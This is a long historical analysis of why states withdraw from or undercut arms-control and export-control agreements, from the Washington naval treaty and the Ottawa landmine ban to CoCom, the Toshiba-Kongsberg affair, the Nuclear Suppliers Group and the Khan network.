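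In March 1935 Hitler renounced the military limits of Versailles. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a fleet 35 per cent the size of its own, and a larger share in submarines. Britain did not consult France or Italy. It wanted to cap German naval building early because it was too weak to face Germany and Japan at once. But 35 per cent of the British capital ship allowance came to about 184,000 tons, more than France's allowance of 175,000. France had accepted its share when Germany was disarmed, and had little reason to accept it now.

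The agreement also allowed Germany to add 35,000 tons to its fleet for every 100,000 that Britain added to counter Japan. So when Japan's departure forced Britain to build more ships, Germany was allowed to build more too. Germany still broke the agreement by building the *Bismarck* several thousand tons over the limit for a battleship. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939.

Japan walked out of the last naval conference in January 1936. In March the United States, Britain and France signed a treaty that did not limit total tonnage. It capped battleships at 35,000 tons and their guns at 14 inches, or 16 inches if any of the Washington powers had not agreed to the lower figure by April 1937. Japan did not agree, so the gun limit became 16 inches. Late in 1937 Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. In 1938 the three signatories raised their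 battleship size limit to 45,000 tons.

### What the naval limits saved

At the opening of the Washington conference, Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, proposed that the three largest navies scrap 66 ships of nearly 1.9 million tons, some of them still under construction. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025), a set of slides by designers of naval wargames, reports that the final treaty required its members to scrap over 1.6 million tons. Many of the ships were old, and the larger saving came from ships that were never built. In the ten years after signing, the five powers together laid down only two battleships, both of which the treaty allowed Britain to build.

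American naval spending fell from about 650 million dollars in 1921 to about 330 million in 1923. Demobilisation after the war explains part of the fall, and some of the money saved on battleships later went into cruisers, so the treaty's overall savings are hard to estimate.

Historians disagree about whether the savings were worth it. Emily Goldman, in *Sunken Treaties* (1994), argues that the Washington limits worked because they were part of a wider political settlement in the Pacific, and that later naval talks failed because they lacked one. Robert Kaufman, in *Arms Control during the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990), thinks the treaties left the United States less able to deter Japan. His argument fits the base freeze well, since the Philippines and Guam were poorly defended in 1941, but it fits the tonnage limits less well because Congress long kept the fleet below them.

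### A ban without the great powers

The negotiators in Washington needed every large navy, because each would limit itself only if the others did. The landmine ban began on the assumption that some states would give up mines even if others did not. In May 1996 governments had tried to tighten an older United Nations agreement on mines, but they worked by consensus, so any state could block a ban. That October Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. The states that wanted one then wrote the text themselves, with help from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of private organisations.

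The final negotiations on a landmine ban, at Oslo in September 1997, allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula. The other states refused, and the United States did not sign. Russia and China also stayed out. In December, 122 countries signed the treaty, now known as the Ottawa Convention. It needed forty ratifications to take effect, and it did so in March 1999. The episode has encouraged proposals for coalitions of middle powers in other fields.

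Such a coalition could form because most of its members gave up little. A state with no plans to lay mines lost nothing by renouncing them, and one with mines in its own fields gained help with clearing them. Few members made their promise depend on what Russia or China did. The exceptions were states that might one day have to stop a Russian army, and they joined anyway, mostly when such an attack seemed unlikely. Lithuania ratified in 2003, Estonia acceded in 2004 and Latvia in 2005, and Finland and Poland followed in 2012 (Delval and Rogers, *Legality and Reality*, 2026).

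### Five exits

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention. JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025) quotes their wish to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April. The three Baltic states gave formal notice on 27 June and became the first states to leave the convention on 27 December 2025. Finland gave notice on 10 July and left on 10 January 2026, and Poland gave notice on 20 August and left on 20 February 2026.

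A member that leaves must explain its reasons in full to the other members and the United Nations Security Council, then wait six months. Estonia blamed Russia's war against Ukraine, which it called "an existential threat to neighbouring states", and said that mines could help to slow an invasion (United Nations notification *Estonia*, 2025). Lithuania's reasons included Russia's extensive use of mines in Ukraine, even though Ukraine was a member (United Nations document, 2025). Poland named Belarus as well as Russia.

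Doubts about American support may also have influenced the timing, since a state that trusts its allies less has more reason to want every weapon it can get. The Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* notes that the ministers' statement followed suggestions from the United States that it might attach conditions to its promise to defend NATO members.

The exit rules gave these states another reason to hurry. If a departing member is at war when its six-month notice period ends, it remains bound until the war is over. The drafters wanted to keep states from dropping the ban when they were most likely to break it. But a government that thinks war is possible within a few years can escape the ban only by leaving early. Delval and Rogers conclude that the five states, having seen what happened to Ukraine, left while they still lawfully could.

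### Ukraine's attempted suspension

Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025) reports that on 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced a decree supporting Ukraine's withdrawal from the landmine convention, which it had joined in 2006. Because Ukraine was at war, withdrawal would not have taken effect until the fighting stopped. Parliament voted to suspend the convention instead, with 299 deputies in favour, and the government notified the United Nations of the suspension on 18 July.

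The convention has no clause on suspension. Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) reports that the Ukrainian law relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which sets general rules for treaties. The article sometimes allows a state to leave or suspend a treaty after an unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine's foreign ministry argued that no one could have foreseen the war when Ukraine joined.

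Delval and Rogers find it hard to justify suspending the mine ban in wartime on the grounds that circumstances have changed. The change must radically transform what the treaty requires, but a ban on using mines in war requires the same thing after war begins. The convention also forbids mines "under any circumstances", and a right to suspend it in wartime would defeat the rule that keeps members at war from leaving. The Washington Treaty, by contrast, let a member at war suspend most of its obligations after giving notice. It limited the fleets that states built in peacetime, whereas the mine ban mainly restricts what armies do in war.

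Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia formally objected to Ukraine's suspension of the treaty, according to the aid organisation NPA's *States Parties Affirm*. The members rejected the suspension at their annual meeting in December 2025, which Ukraine did not attend. They only expressed "regret" over the five withdrawals, Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, and New Zealand, speaking also for four Latin American countries, complained that this was too weak.

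Despite all this, Ukraine has since acquired, produced and used new mines, including some that drones deliver, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Another member could sue only if it first showed that members may do so over a breach that did not harm them. The members most likely to sue are also Ukraine's friends. The United States, which is outside the treaty and was then Ukraine's main arms supplier, had already sent it mines of the banned type in late 2024, a clear case of backfilling by an ally.

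### Most members stayed

Defenders of the ban point out that few members have left. The treaty had 166 members before the withdrawals and 162 in November 2026, after five left and Lebanon joined during a conflict on its own territory. Human Rights Watch reports that 157 of the 162 say they hold no stockpiles, and that members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. In *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (The National, 2026), the campaign's director, Tamar Gabelnick, said that the withdrawals and new production "do not define the treaty".

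They also argue that the stigma attached to mines restrains countries outside the treaty. The best evidence is the United States, which never joined. Abramson reports that it produced no new landmines, used the banned kind only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and sent none abroad until the transfers to Ukraine. It had no legal duty to hold back, so its conduct suggests that the ban changed what its leaders were willing to be seen doing. But the restraint depended on who was in office. In December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, removed geographic limits on the use of mines and left much of the decision to commanders.

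New production may matter more than the number of members. The National reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines and that its officials have raised the possibility of exporting them to allies. Poland's planned stock equals more than a quarter of all the mines members have destroyed since the ban began. Finland plans to make a million mines from 2028. Exports by Poland, a former member, would revive a trade that the coalition had nearly ended. These are still plans, and Delval and Rogers say the Baltic states would lay mines only once fighting began.

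Casualty figures are of little use in judging the withdrawals. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, but half of them were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty. In Syria, many of the victims were refugees returning to land that armies had mined years earlier.

As its defenders say, the landmine ban still holds for most of the world. That is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because most of the 162 members have not had to fight a large army that uses mines. The ban has held up poorly among members with reason to fear Russia. Norway, which also borders Russia, is an important exception, having stayed in the treaty and objected to Ukraine's suspension of it.

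### Leaving for gain and leaving from fear

Japan left the naval treaty mainly to gain a higher rank than the treaty gave it. Its rivals had accepted limits and were largely keeping to them. The five states that left the mine ban wanted a defence against a state that the ban did not bind, and had no quarrel with the other members.

Governments have an interest in blurring the distinction between fear and ambition, since fear is a more respectable reason for leaving. Japanese officers also spoke of security, and they had a defensive argument for their old claim to 70 per cent of American naval strength. But by 1934 Japan was demanding full equality and expanding in China, which that argument did not cover. To tell the two motives apart, it helps to ask whether the state that the leaver fears is inside the agreement and complying, and whether the leaver asks for more than its own account of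 its defence would justify.

The two kinds of exit harm the remaining members differently. Japan's new battleships threatened the United States and Britain, so its departure gave them a reason to stop restraining themselves. Polish mines do not threaten Portugal or Brazil, which give up no more by keeping the ban than they did before. This is largely why one departure ended the naval limits, while five did not end the mine ban. Withdrawals driven by fear can still spread among states that face the same enemy, as they did along Russia's border within two months.

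Penalties also work better against governments that leave for gain than against those that leave out of fear. A government seeking an advantage may stay if it expects the others to cancel that advantage. The United States could have outbuilt Japan, though before 1934 it had given little sign that it would. A government that fears invasion will put up with a great deal of criticism or lost trade, and its partners may not want to punish it. Canada, which had led the campaign for the landmine ban, regretted the withdrawals but blamed Russia for them, and Canadian troops lead the NATO force that helps to defend Latvia.

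## CoCom: the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc

Through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, the United States and its allies agreed from 1950 to 1994 on goods and know-how that they would not sell to the Soviet Union, its allies or communist China. Members gave up sales but kept their own weapons. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) traces the export controls to NATO's decision in the early 1950s to rely on better equipment to offset larger Soviet forces.

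A single capable supplier could break the embargo on any product by selling it to the Soviet bloc. The seller kept all the profit, while the whole alliance bore the military harm.

### Lists, vetoes and national enforcement

CoCom began work in Paris with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. By 1953 it had fifteen, including West Germany and Japan. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989. No treaty bound them. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a study for the US Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment (1979) doubted that the founders ever wrote their understanding down. Secrecy helped keep some governments in CoCom, since their parliaments or courts might have objected. West German officials thought a formal organisation would probably collapse, because France would refuse to acknowledge it publicly.

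The members kept separate lists of weapons, nuclear equipment, and civilian goods with military uses, such as jet engines and computers. They argued mostly over the civilian list. They refused to sell some of the goods on it, sold others up to a quota, and sold the rest on condition that the exporting country monitored how the buyer used them. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. By July 1958 it had fallen to 118, and in the 1970s it stayed at about 150.

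A government that wanted to sell an embargoed item had to request an exception, and any other member could veto it. Refusals were rare. In 1977 members considered 1,087 requests and turned down 31, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. The United States also made 419 of the requests itself, largely because American firms led the world in computers. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977.

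Taking an item off the list also required unanimity. The National Academies' 1987 *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* criticised this rule. One member's objection could keep an item on the list after other members had stopped believing it should be controlled, and they might then enforce the control carelessly. The veto gave Washington much more power over what was on the list than over what its allies' firms did.

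Each member government enforced the embargo itself. According to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989), CoCom had about a dozen permanent staff, a budget of roughly $500,000 and no power to punish anyone. Norway had six officials overseeing export licences, while the US Department of Commerce had 488 in its licensing office. A member could openly override a CoCom refusal by citing its national interest, but members did this only about a dozen times in thirty years. More often, a government with an awkward case didn't submit it to CoCom.

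In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, asked for permission to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-shaping presses. The US government refused, then changed its mind because a French firm was already selling similar machines. CoCom still rejected the request because France had never admitted to those sales. Cyril Bath followed the rules and lost the order, even though the Soviet Union already had similar presses from the French firm.

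### What the United States offered and threatened

At first the United States had enormous leverage. In 1949 it gave western Europe almost 6.3 billion dollars in aid, more than three times the value of western Europe's entire trade with eastern Europe. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end aid to any country that shipped restricted goods to the communist states. A country that defected therefore stood to lose far more in aid than it would have gained in trade.

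Washington never carried out its threat to cut off aid. The president could waive the penalty if it would harm American security, and an exception from CoCom gave him grounds for a waiver. The Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether the threat had deterred sales or whether Washington had merely avoided disputes with its allies. By 1955, western Europe's trade with the east was worth more than American aid.

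The allies stayed in CoCom after the money shrank, partly because all of them wanted to keep weapons from the Soviet Union. They also wanted to restrain one another. Some West German officials thought that without CoCom Japan would be less careful about what it sold to eastern Europe. Japan could also cite CoCom's list when refusing Chinese or Soviet requests for things it preferred not to sell. For commercial reasons, French and German companies watched foreign competitors for illicit sales.

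The United States still had its technology to bargain with. A foreign company that wanted to resell certain American goods, or products containing American parts, needed permission from Washington. Allied governments thought this infringed their sovereignty, and many companies ignored the rule when the American content was small. Europeans also suspected Washington of delaying their licences to help American firms. The National Academies' panel looked for evidence that the United States used exceptions to gain an unfair commercial advantage, and found none.

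### Britain drops the China list

During the Korean War the allies restricted trade with China more severely than trade with the Soviet Union. They kept the difference after the fighting ended, and it widened in 1954 when they shortened the list of restricted exports to the Soviet Union. British exporters resented the difference. Members could legally sell the Soviet Union goods that they could not sell China, and the Soviet Union could pass those goods on to China.

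The allies first weakened the rules through exceptions. Kalijarvi (1957), in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*, reported that requests to ship embargoed goods to China had risen from $3 million in 1954 to more than $79 million in 1956. US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked Britain, in a *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* of December 1955, not to act alone before the two governments had talked. Britain waited, but by April 1957 more than a hundred members of Parliament had signed a motion deploring the harm to British trade.

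After three weeks of talks in Paris, Foreign Secretary Selwyn Lloyd told Parliament on 30 May 1957 that Britain would use the same lists for China as for the Soviet bloc, and that he expected most of the other allies to follow (Hansard, 1957). They did, and the separate committee for China soon ceased to operate.

Britain announced this defection itself and faced no penalty. President Eisenhower said publicly that he saw little advantage in the stricter rules. That June, Harold Macmillan wrote in *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower* that he was pleased the matter had caused so little trouble in Congress. British exporters could now sell more freely to China, though trade remained small at first. CIA analysts had estimated that China might save about $35 million in prices and transport, which suggests that the stricter rules had mainly made its imports more expensive.

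CoCom recovered by requiring less of its members. Britain had abandoned one set of rules but stayed in the organisation and continued to enforce the rules for the Soviet Union. The United States kept its own much wider ban on trade with China until 1971.

### The Siberian pipeline

In the 1970s the allies loosened the controls and sold more to the east. The CIA attributed the loosening to the hope of trade during détente, growing Soviet ability to make the listed goods, and new suppliers outside CoCom. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded the other members to stop granting exceptions for the Soviet Union. It then tried to impose further restrictions over a pipeline from Siberia to western Europe.

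European banks and companies had agreed to finance and equip the pipeline, and the Soviet Union would pay with gas. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, Ronald Reagan barred American firms from supplying equipment for it. He also proposed adding oil and gas equipment to the CoCom list, but the allies resisted. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms making American designs under licence. Some of those firms had already signed contracts.

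Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to deliver. Britain used a law that let it forbid companies to comply with foreign trade rules, and France ordered the French subsidiary of the American company Dresser to ship its compressors. Washington then denied American goods or technology to the companies that obeyed their own governments. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November in return for joint studies of trade with the east, and the pipeline was carrying gas to western Europe by 1984.

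European suppliers kept their contracts and the Soviet Union got its pipeline. Komatsu of Japan took orders for pipelaying machines that the American company Caterpillar had lost, a case of backfilling by an ally. The Europeans had not broken any CoCom rule, because the equipment was not on CoCom's list. The United States was trying to enforce a restriction that its partners had never accepted. It also kept selling grain to the Soviet Union, so its demand that Europeans give up valuable contracts looked self-serving.

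The quarrel did surprisingly little damage to CoCom. Ministers had met in January 1982, for the first time in about 25 years, and met again in April 1983 and February 1985. They added machine tools, equipment for making semiconductors, and software to the list, and removed simpler computers. The National Academies' panel concluded that CoCom recovered because no ally disputed the military danger of selling advanced technology to Moscow. It warned that using CoCom to punish the Soviet Union for its foreign policy put that agreement at risk.

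### Milling machines for Leningrad

The best-known breach was secret and involved machines for making submarine propellers. An enemy can track a submarine by its propeller noise, and spies in the US Navy had warned Moscow how well the Americans could hear Soviet boats. A smoother propeller is quieter, but cutting one requires a machine that can move its tool in many directions at once. CoCom banned the sale to the Soviet bloc of machines with three or more independently controlled axes.

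In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company, to find a supplier. Wako Koeki approached Toshiba Machine, which agreed to sell four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million. Kongsberg, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that guided them. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that the machines had two axes and were for an electricity utility. Kongsberg likewise told Norwegian officials that its computers were for simpler equipment. Engineers installed the machines at a shipyard in Leningrad. Toshiba Machine later sold four five-axis machines for another $10.7 million.

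Accounts differ on how the sale was discovered. Japanese officials said a Wako Koeki employee wrote to CoCom in late 1985 after failing to extract money for his silence. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from several clues. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) gives a version in which one clue was that Soviet submarines had become quieter. In either account, the machines had been in use for at least a year before any outsider found out. The public learned of the sale in April 1987.

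Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which was estimated to cost the company more than 100 million dollars in sales. A Tokyo court fined the company 15,000 dollars and gave two executives suspended sentences. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that the charges concerned later shipments of parts and software because the three-year limit for prosecuting the machine sales had passed. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager.

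The Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban Toshiba's products, but American companies that depended on Toshiba lobbied against the ban. A 1988 law barred imports from Toshiba Machine for three years, with exceptions for contracts signed before 30 June 1987. According to the U.S. Code, it also created penalties for foreign companies whose future violations of CoCom rules seriously harmed Western security. Japan objected that punishing a Japanese company was its own responsibility.

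The export ban was a far stronger deterrent than the fine. Toshiba Machine had sold the eight machines for about 28 million dollars, and the ban cost it more than 100 million in lost sales. If the company had expected that penalty, a chance of about 28 per cent of being caught would have made the deal unattractive. But CoCom had no inspectors, and no company had reason to expect such a penalty before 1987.

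The Soviet navy gained most, but how much is uncertain. A Pentagon official estimated that it had saved seven to ten years of propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion in response. Japan disputed the damage, and King's College London reports estimates of it ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, Norwegian police later found that French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviet Union 140 sophisticated milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. The eight Japanese machines therefore cannot explain the whole improvement, and most of the sellers escaped the punishment Toshiba received.

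CoCom came out of the affair stronger. Japan lengthened its prison terms for export violations and planned to raise its number of inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway proposed a new export law and more licensing staff. Both governments faced an embarrassing case at home and an angry ally whose market and protection they needed.

### Sweden, Switzerland and Austria

Neutral countries could not join an embargo against one side without damaging their neutrality. Sweden and Switzerland made some of the products on the list, and goods from CoCom countries could reach the Soviet bloc through Sweden, Switzerland or Austria. In 1951 Switzerland quietly agreed with American negotiators to limit its strategic exports. Sweden also cooperated informally. The Office of Technology Assessment described Sweden and Switzerland as somewhat unpredictable, but unwilling to provoke a serious confrontation over a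 sale.

In the 1980s Washington asked neutral governments for firmer commitments to stop the re-export of listed goods, control equivalent products of their own, and help with enforcement. In return, American law offered cooperating countries the easier licences that CoCom members received. Countries that refused risked losing access to American technology. In 1984 Datasaab, a Swedish company, paid the United States about 3 million dollars over controlled American components in an air traffic system it had sold to the Soviet Union.

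The neutrals accepted part of this, agreeing to protect selected goods that came from CoCom countries but in most cases leaving their own products uncontrolled. This solved much of the problem while CoCom members made nearly all the best equipment, but was likely to solve less of it as more countries learned to make such equipment. By 1987 the National Academies' panel was worried about newly industrialising countries such as Singapore, which applied few controls and had less to gain from the terms Washington was offering.

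### Evidence from other embargoes

The political scientist Lisa Martin studied 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945 in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992). She found that other states cooperated more when an international institution called for sanctions and when the leading state accepted substantial costs itself. Accepting such costs shows that the leader is serious, whereas American grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1982 made the United States look less so.

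*Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Daniel Drezner, 2000) examines why earlier statistical work had found that sanctions succeeded less often when more states cooperated. Drezner used the standard catalogue of sanctions, which covers just over a hundred episodes, to test whether such coalitions bargained badly with the target or failed to keep their own members committed. The evidence favoured the second explanation. Without the support of an international organisation, members broke their promises and resumed trade, and a target that expected this could wait for it to happen.

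*Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies* (Early, 2009) examined 77 cases from 1950 to 1990 and found that close allies of the state imposing sanctions were more likely than other states to undercut the sanctions by trading with the target. Commercial motives explained this trade better than political rivalry did. An ally's companies see a chance to profit, and the leading state hesitates to punish an ally whose help it needs elsewhere. The Battle Act fits this pattern well, since no president imposed its penalties.

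These results should be applied to CoCom with care. Most sanctions try to make a government change its policy, whereas CoCom tried to deny the Soviet bloc particular goods, and could succeed even if Moscow conceded nothing. States may also turn to an organisation when they already agree, and the organisation then gets credit for agreement that already existed. Still, unlike Drezner's failing coalitions, CoCom held weekly meetings at which members had to explain their sales to one another, even though it could not punish them.

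### Whether the embargo achieved its aim

In *Economic Containment*, Michael Mastanduno separates two aims that American officials often combined, denying the Soviet Union goods of direct military use and weakening its whole economy. He argues that the allies cooperated effectively on the military aim when Washington led well, which included restraining its own exports. Outside the tense years around the Korean War, they would not join a campaign against the Soviet economy. The pipeline dispute supports his argument, since the governments that defied Washington over gas were also tightening controls on semiconductors.

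CoCom did fairly well at its military aim. The National Academies' panel called it "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect". Plenty of technology still got through. American intelligence estimated that as many as 5,000 Soviet military research projects benefited from Western technology in the 1980s. The main Soviet series of large computers copied IBM's 360, and the Agat personal computer copied the Apple II. But the first Soviet copies of the 360 appeared about seven years after IBM announced it, and the Agat was similarly late. A delay of several years was valuable to an alliance that wanted to keep a technological lead, even if the Soviet Union eventually got the technology.

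CoCom's contribution to the delay is harder to measure. Soviet factories struggled to make reliable electronics even from stolen designs, and the planned economy gave managers little reason to innovate. CoCom probably lengthened a lag that would have existed anyway.

### Dissolution and Wassenaar

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet bloc broke up. Its members shortened its lists of restricted goods in 1990 and dissolved the organisation on 31 March 1994, keeping many of the controls in national law. In July 1996 they and a wider group of states, including Russia, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. The arrangement now has 42 members.

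Wassenaar's members agree on common control lists by consensus, but each decides for itself what to license, and none can veto another's sales. The arrangement is not aimed at a named enemy. Members report the sales they have refused. If one approves a sale of certain sensitive goods that another has refused within the past three years, it must notify the rest, usually after the decision. The United States had wanted stronger rules, but its allies would not keep a veto once the shared threat was gone.

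Russia is a member and can block any change to the lists, so they are now hard to update. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and several allies have increasingly coordinated new controls outside the arrangement, including those on advanced chips for China.

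## Nuclear plants and armed drones: agreements among suppliers

In the 1970s, the countries that sold nuclear equipment agreed on rules for what they would sell, and those rules are still in force. Unlike CoCom's members, these countries had no common enemy, and the two most powerful, the United States and the Soviet Union, were enemies of each other. A later agreement on missiles, which also covers large drones, has done much less to limit who owns those drones. Israel and China, two of the main drone makers, never joined it.

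### Reactors in return for renouncing the bomb

Two processes connect nuclear power with nuclear weapons. Enrichment raises the share of uranium atoms that split easily, to a few per cent for most power stations and to about 90 per cent for a bomb. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, and plutonium can also fuel a bomb. A country with a reactor but no enrichment or reprocessing plant cannot make the material for a weapon.

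The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civil nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

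*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper about races in AI and other technologies, offers a reason why such a trade might last when simple payments would not. A leader that pays a laggard to stay out of a race will stop paying once the laggard has fallen too far behind to catch up. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

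The same technology may bring the laggard closer to a weapon. Kroenig found in *Importing the Bomb* that states which received sensitive nuclear assistance were more likely to build nuclear weapons. Miller (2022) argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that ordinary power programmes rarely have this effect, because they attract scrutiny and make a country dependent on foreign suppliers who can cut it off. The two claims are compatible, since a power station is much less useful for making a bomb than a reprocessing plant.

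The treaty did not ban the sale of reprocessing plants. It required exporters to insist on inspection of what they sold, but a buyer outside the treaty could keep inspectors out of its other plants. A member could also build up its nuclear industry and then leave the treaty on three months' notice. From 1971 the Zangger Committee, a group of suppliers, worked on a common list of exports that required inspection, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. But France, a leading exporter, had not signed the treaty.

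Suppose that selling a reprocessing plant earns the seller 5 but, by bringing another country closer to the bomb, harms each of seven suppliers, including the seller, by 2. The seller gains 3 overall, while the seven together lose 9. If a supplier refuses the contract and a rival takes it, the supplier that refused loses 2 and earns nothing. Each will refuse only if it expects the others to refuse too, and the treaty gave suppliers little reason to expect that.

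### India's test and the London talks

India, which had refused to sign the treaty, exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, and the United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water. An American firm had helped design the reprocessing plant. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful explosion.

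India had bargained well for its equipment. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) describes how Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow in July 1955 while the Americans were arranging to set up a reactor near Bombay. Indian officials would not say whether they had reached an agreement with the Soviet Union, and later told the Americans what Moscow could offer. They also let Britain know about their talks with France. Britain then gave India the designs for a reactor that was better than the French one and left India with more control over it. India refused international inspection of the plants it imported and made separate arrangements with each seller.

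On 23 April 1975 seven suppliers met confidentially in London: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. The meeting was the beginning of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal*, written to Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, reports that the seven generally agreed on several conditions of sale. One required buyers to promise not to use imports to make any nuclear explosive, which would rule out India's excuse.

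US officials thought the group would be of little use without France. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) concludes that France made the group possible, but also weakened its rules to what the least willing member would accept. The suppliers mainly disagreed over full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear plants, including those it built itself. They completed their guidelines in November 1975 without this requirement. A year later Britain proposed it again, and most delegations supported it. France had been the only opponent at the previous meeting, according to a British report, FCO (1976).

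The published guidelines of 1978 asked members to use restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, but did not forbid such sales. Full-scope safeguards became a general condition of new sales only in 1992, the year France joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By then France had belonged to the suppliers' group for seventeen years without being a party to the treaty. This suited the other suppliers, because they needed France to restrain its exports more than they needed it to join the treaty.

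The group now has 48 participating governments, which *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025) describes as competitors for the same global market. They adopt rules by consensus and apply them through their own export laws. Members cannot veto one another's sales, as CoCom members could, and the group has no inspectors or penalties.

### Brazil, Pakistan and South Korea

Three contracts tested whether allies of the United States would give up sales that it thought dangerous.

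West Germany ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in May 1975. In June, two months after the first London meeting, it agreed to sell up to eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology, to Brazil, which was outside the treaty. The contract was worth several billion dollars. The United States had helped bring about the sale by ending its guarantees of new reactor fuel supplies in 1974. West Germany insisted on inspections but refused to cancel, even after President Carter sent his vice-president to argue against the sale in January 1977.

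Brazil did not get a bomb from the German technology, but American pressure on Bonn had little to do with this outcome. Brazil finished only one of the eight planned reactors, in 2000, and the enrichment process it had bought never became practical. Its navy secretly developed a different process. After civilian rule returned, Brazil and Argentina opened their plants to each other's inspectors, and Brazil joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1998.

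France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea. South Korea had begun looking for a nuclear option after President Nixon announced in 1969 that Asian allies must do more to defend themselves. Gheorghe shows that Washington pressed everyone involved. Canada threatened to withhold reactors South Korea wanted, and the United States threatened to withdraw funding for reactors it had already sold. France agreed to give up the contract if compensated. Seoul began to back down in January 1976, and its deal with France ended within the year.

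Pakistan was harder to stop, because the United States had no troops there to withdraw and India had already tested a bomb. France held to the contract until 1978. By then French engineers had delivered most of the drawings, and Pakistan was already working on enrichment too.

In these disputes the allies gave up future sales more readily than contracts they had already signed, as in the quarrel over the Siberian pipeline. France announced in December 1976 that it would export no more reprocessing plants, and West Germany followed in June 1977. A year earlier, Vest (1976) had reported in *London Nuclear Suppliers Meeting* that France supported a moratorium on such exports but the Germans were uneasy, largely because of Brazil.

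France also continued to undercut its partners in smaller sales. In 1978 it sold Romania shielded rooms for handling radioactive fuel, at a lower price and with less intrusive inspections than an American company had offered. In 1985, Romanian scientists used the rooms to extract a small amount of plutonium.

Washington had most success where it could put pressure on the buyer directly. Bell (2023) lists West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan among the friendly governments that the United States coerced or persuaded to abandon nuclear weapons programmes. All four relied to some degree on American protection, which gave Washington leverage that an agreement among suppliers could not have provided.

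### The Khan network

Pakistan's enrichment programme began with stolen designs. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. He took designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and a list of the firms that made their parts. Pakistan then bought components from companies in western Europe. Many were not on any control list, because the lists named finished equipment.

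From the late 1980s Khan and his associates sold the technology to Iran, then to North Korea and Libya. Libya ordered a complete enrichment plant and received a bomb design. In October 2003 American and European officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory to Libya, and Libya renounced its programme that December. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. Pakistani officials said he had acted alone, which many experts doubt.

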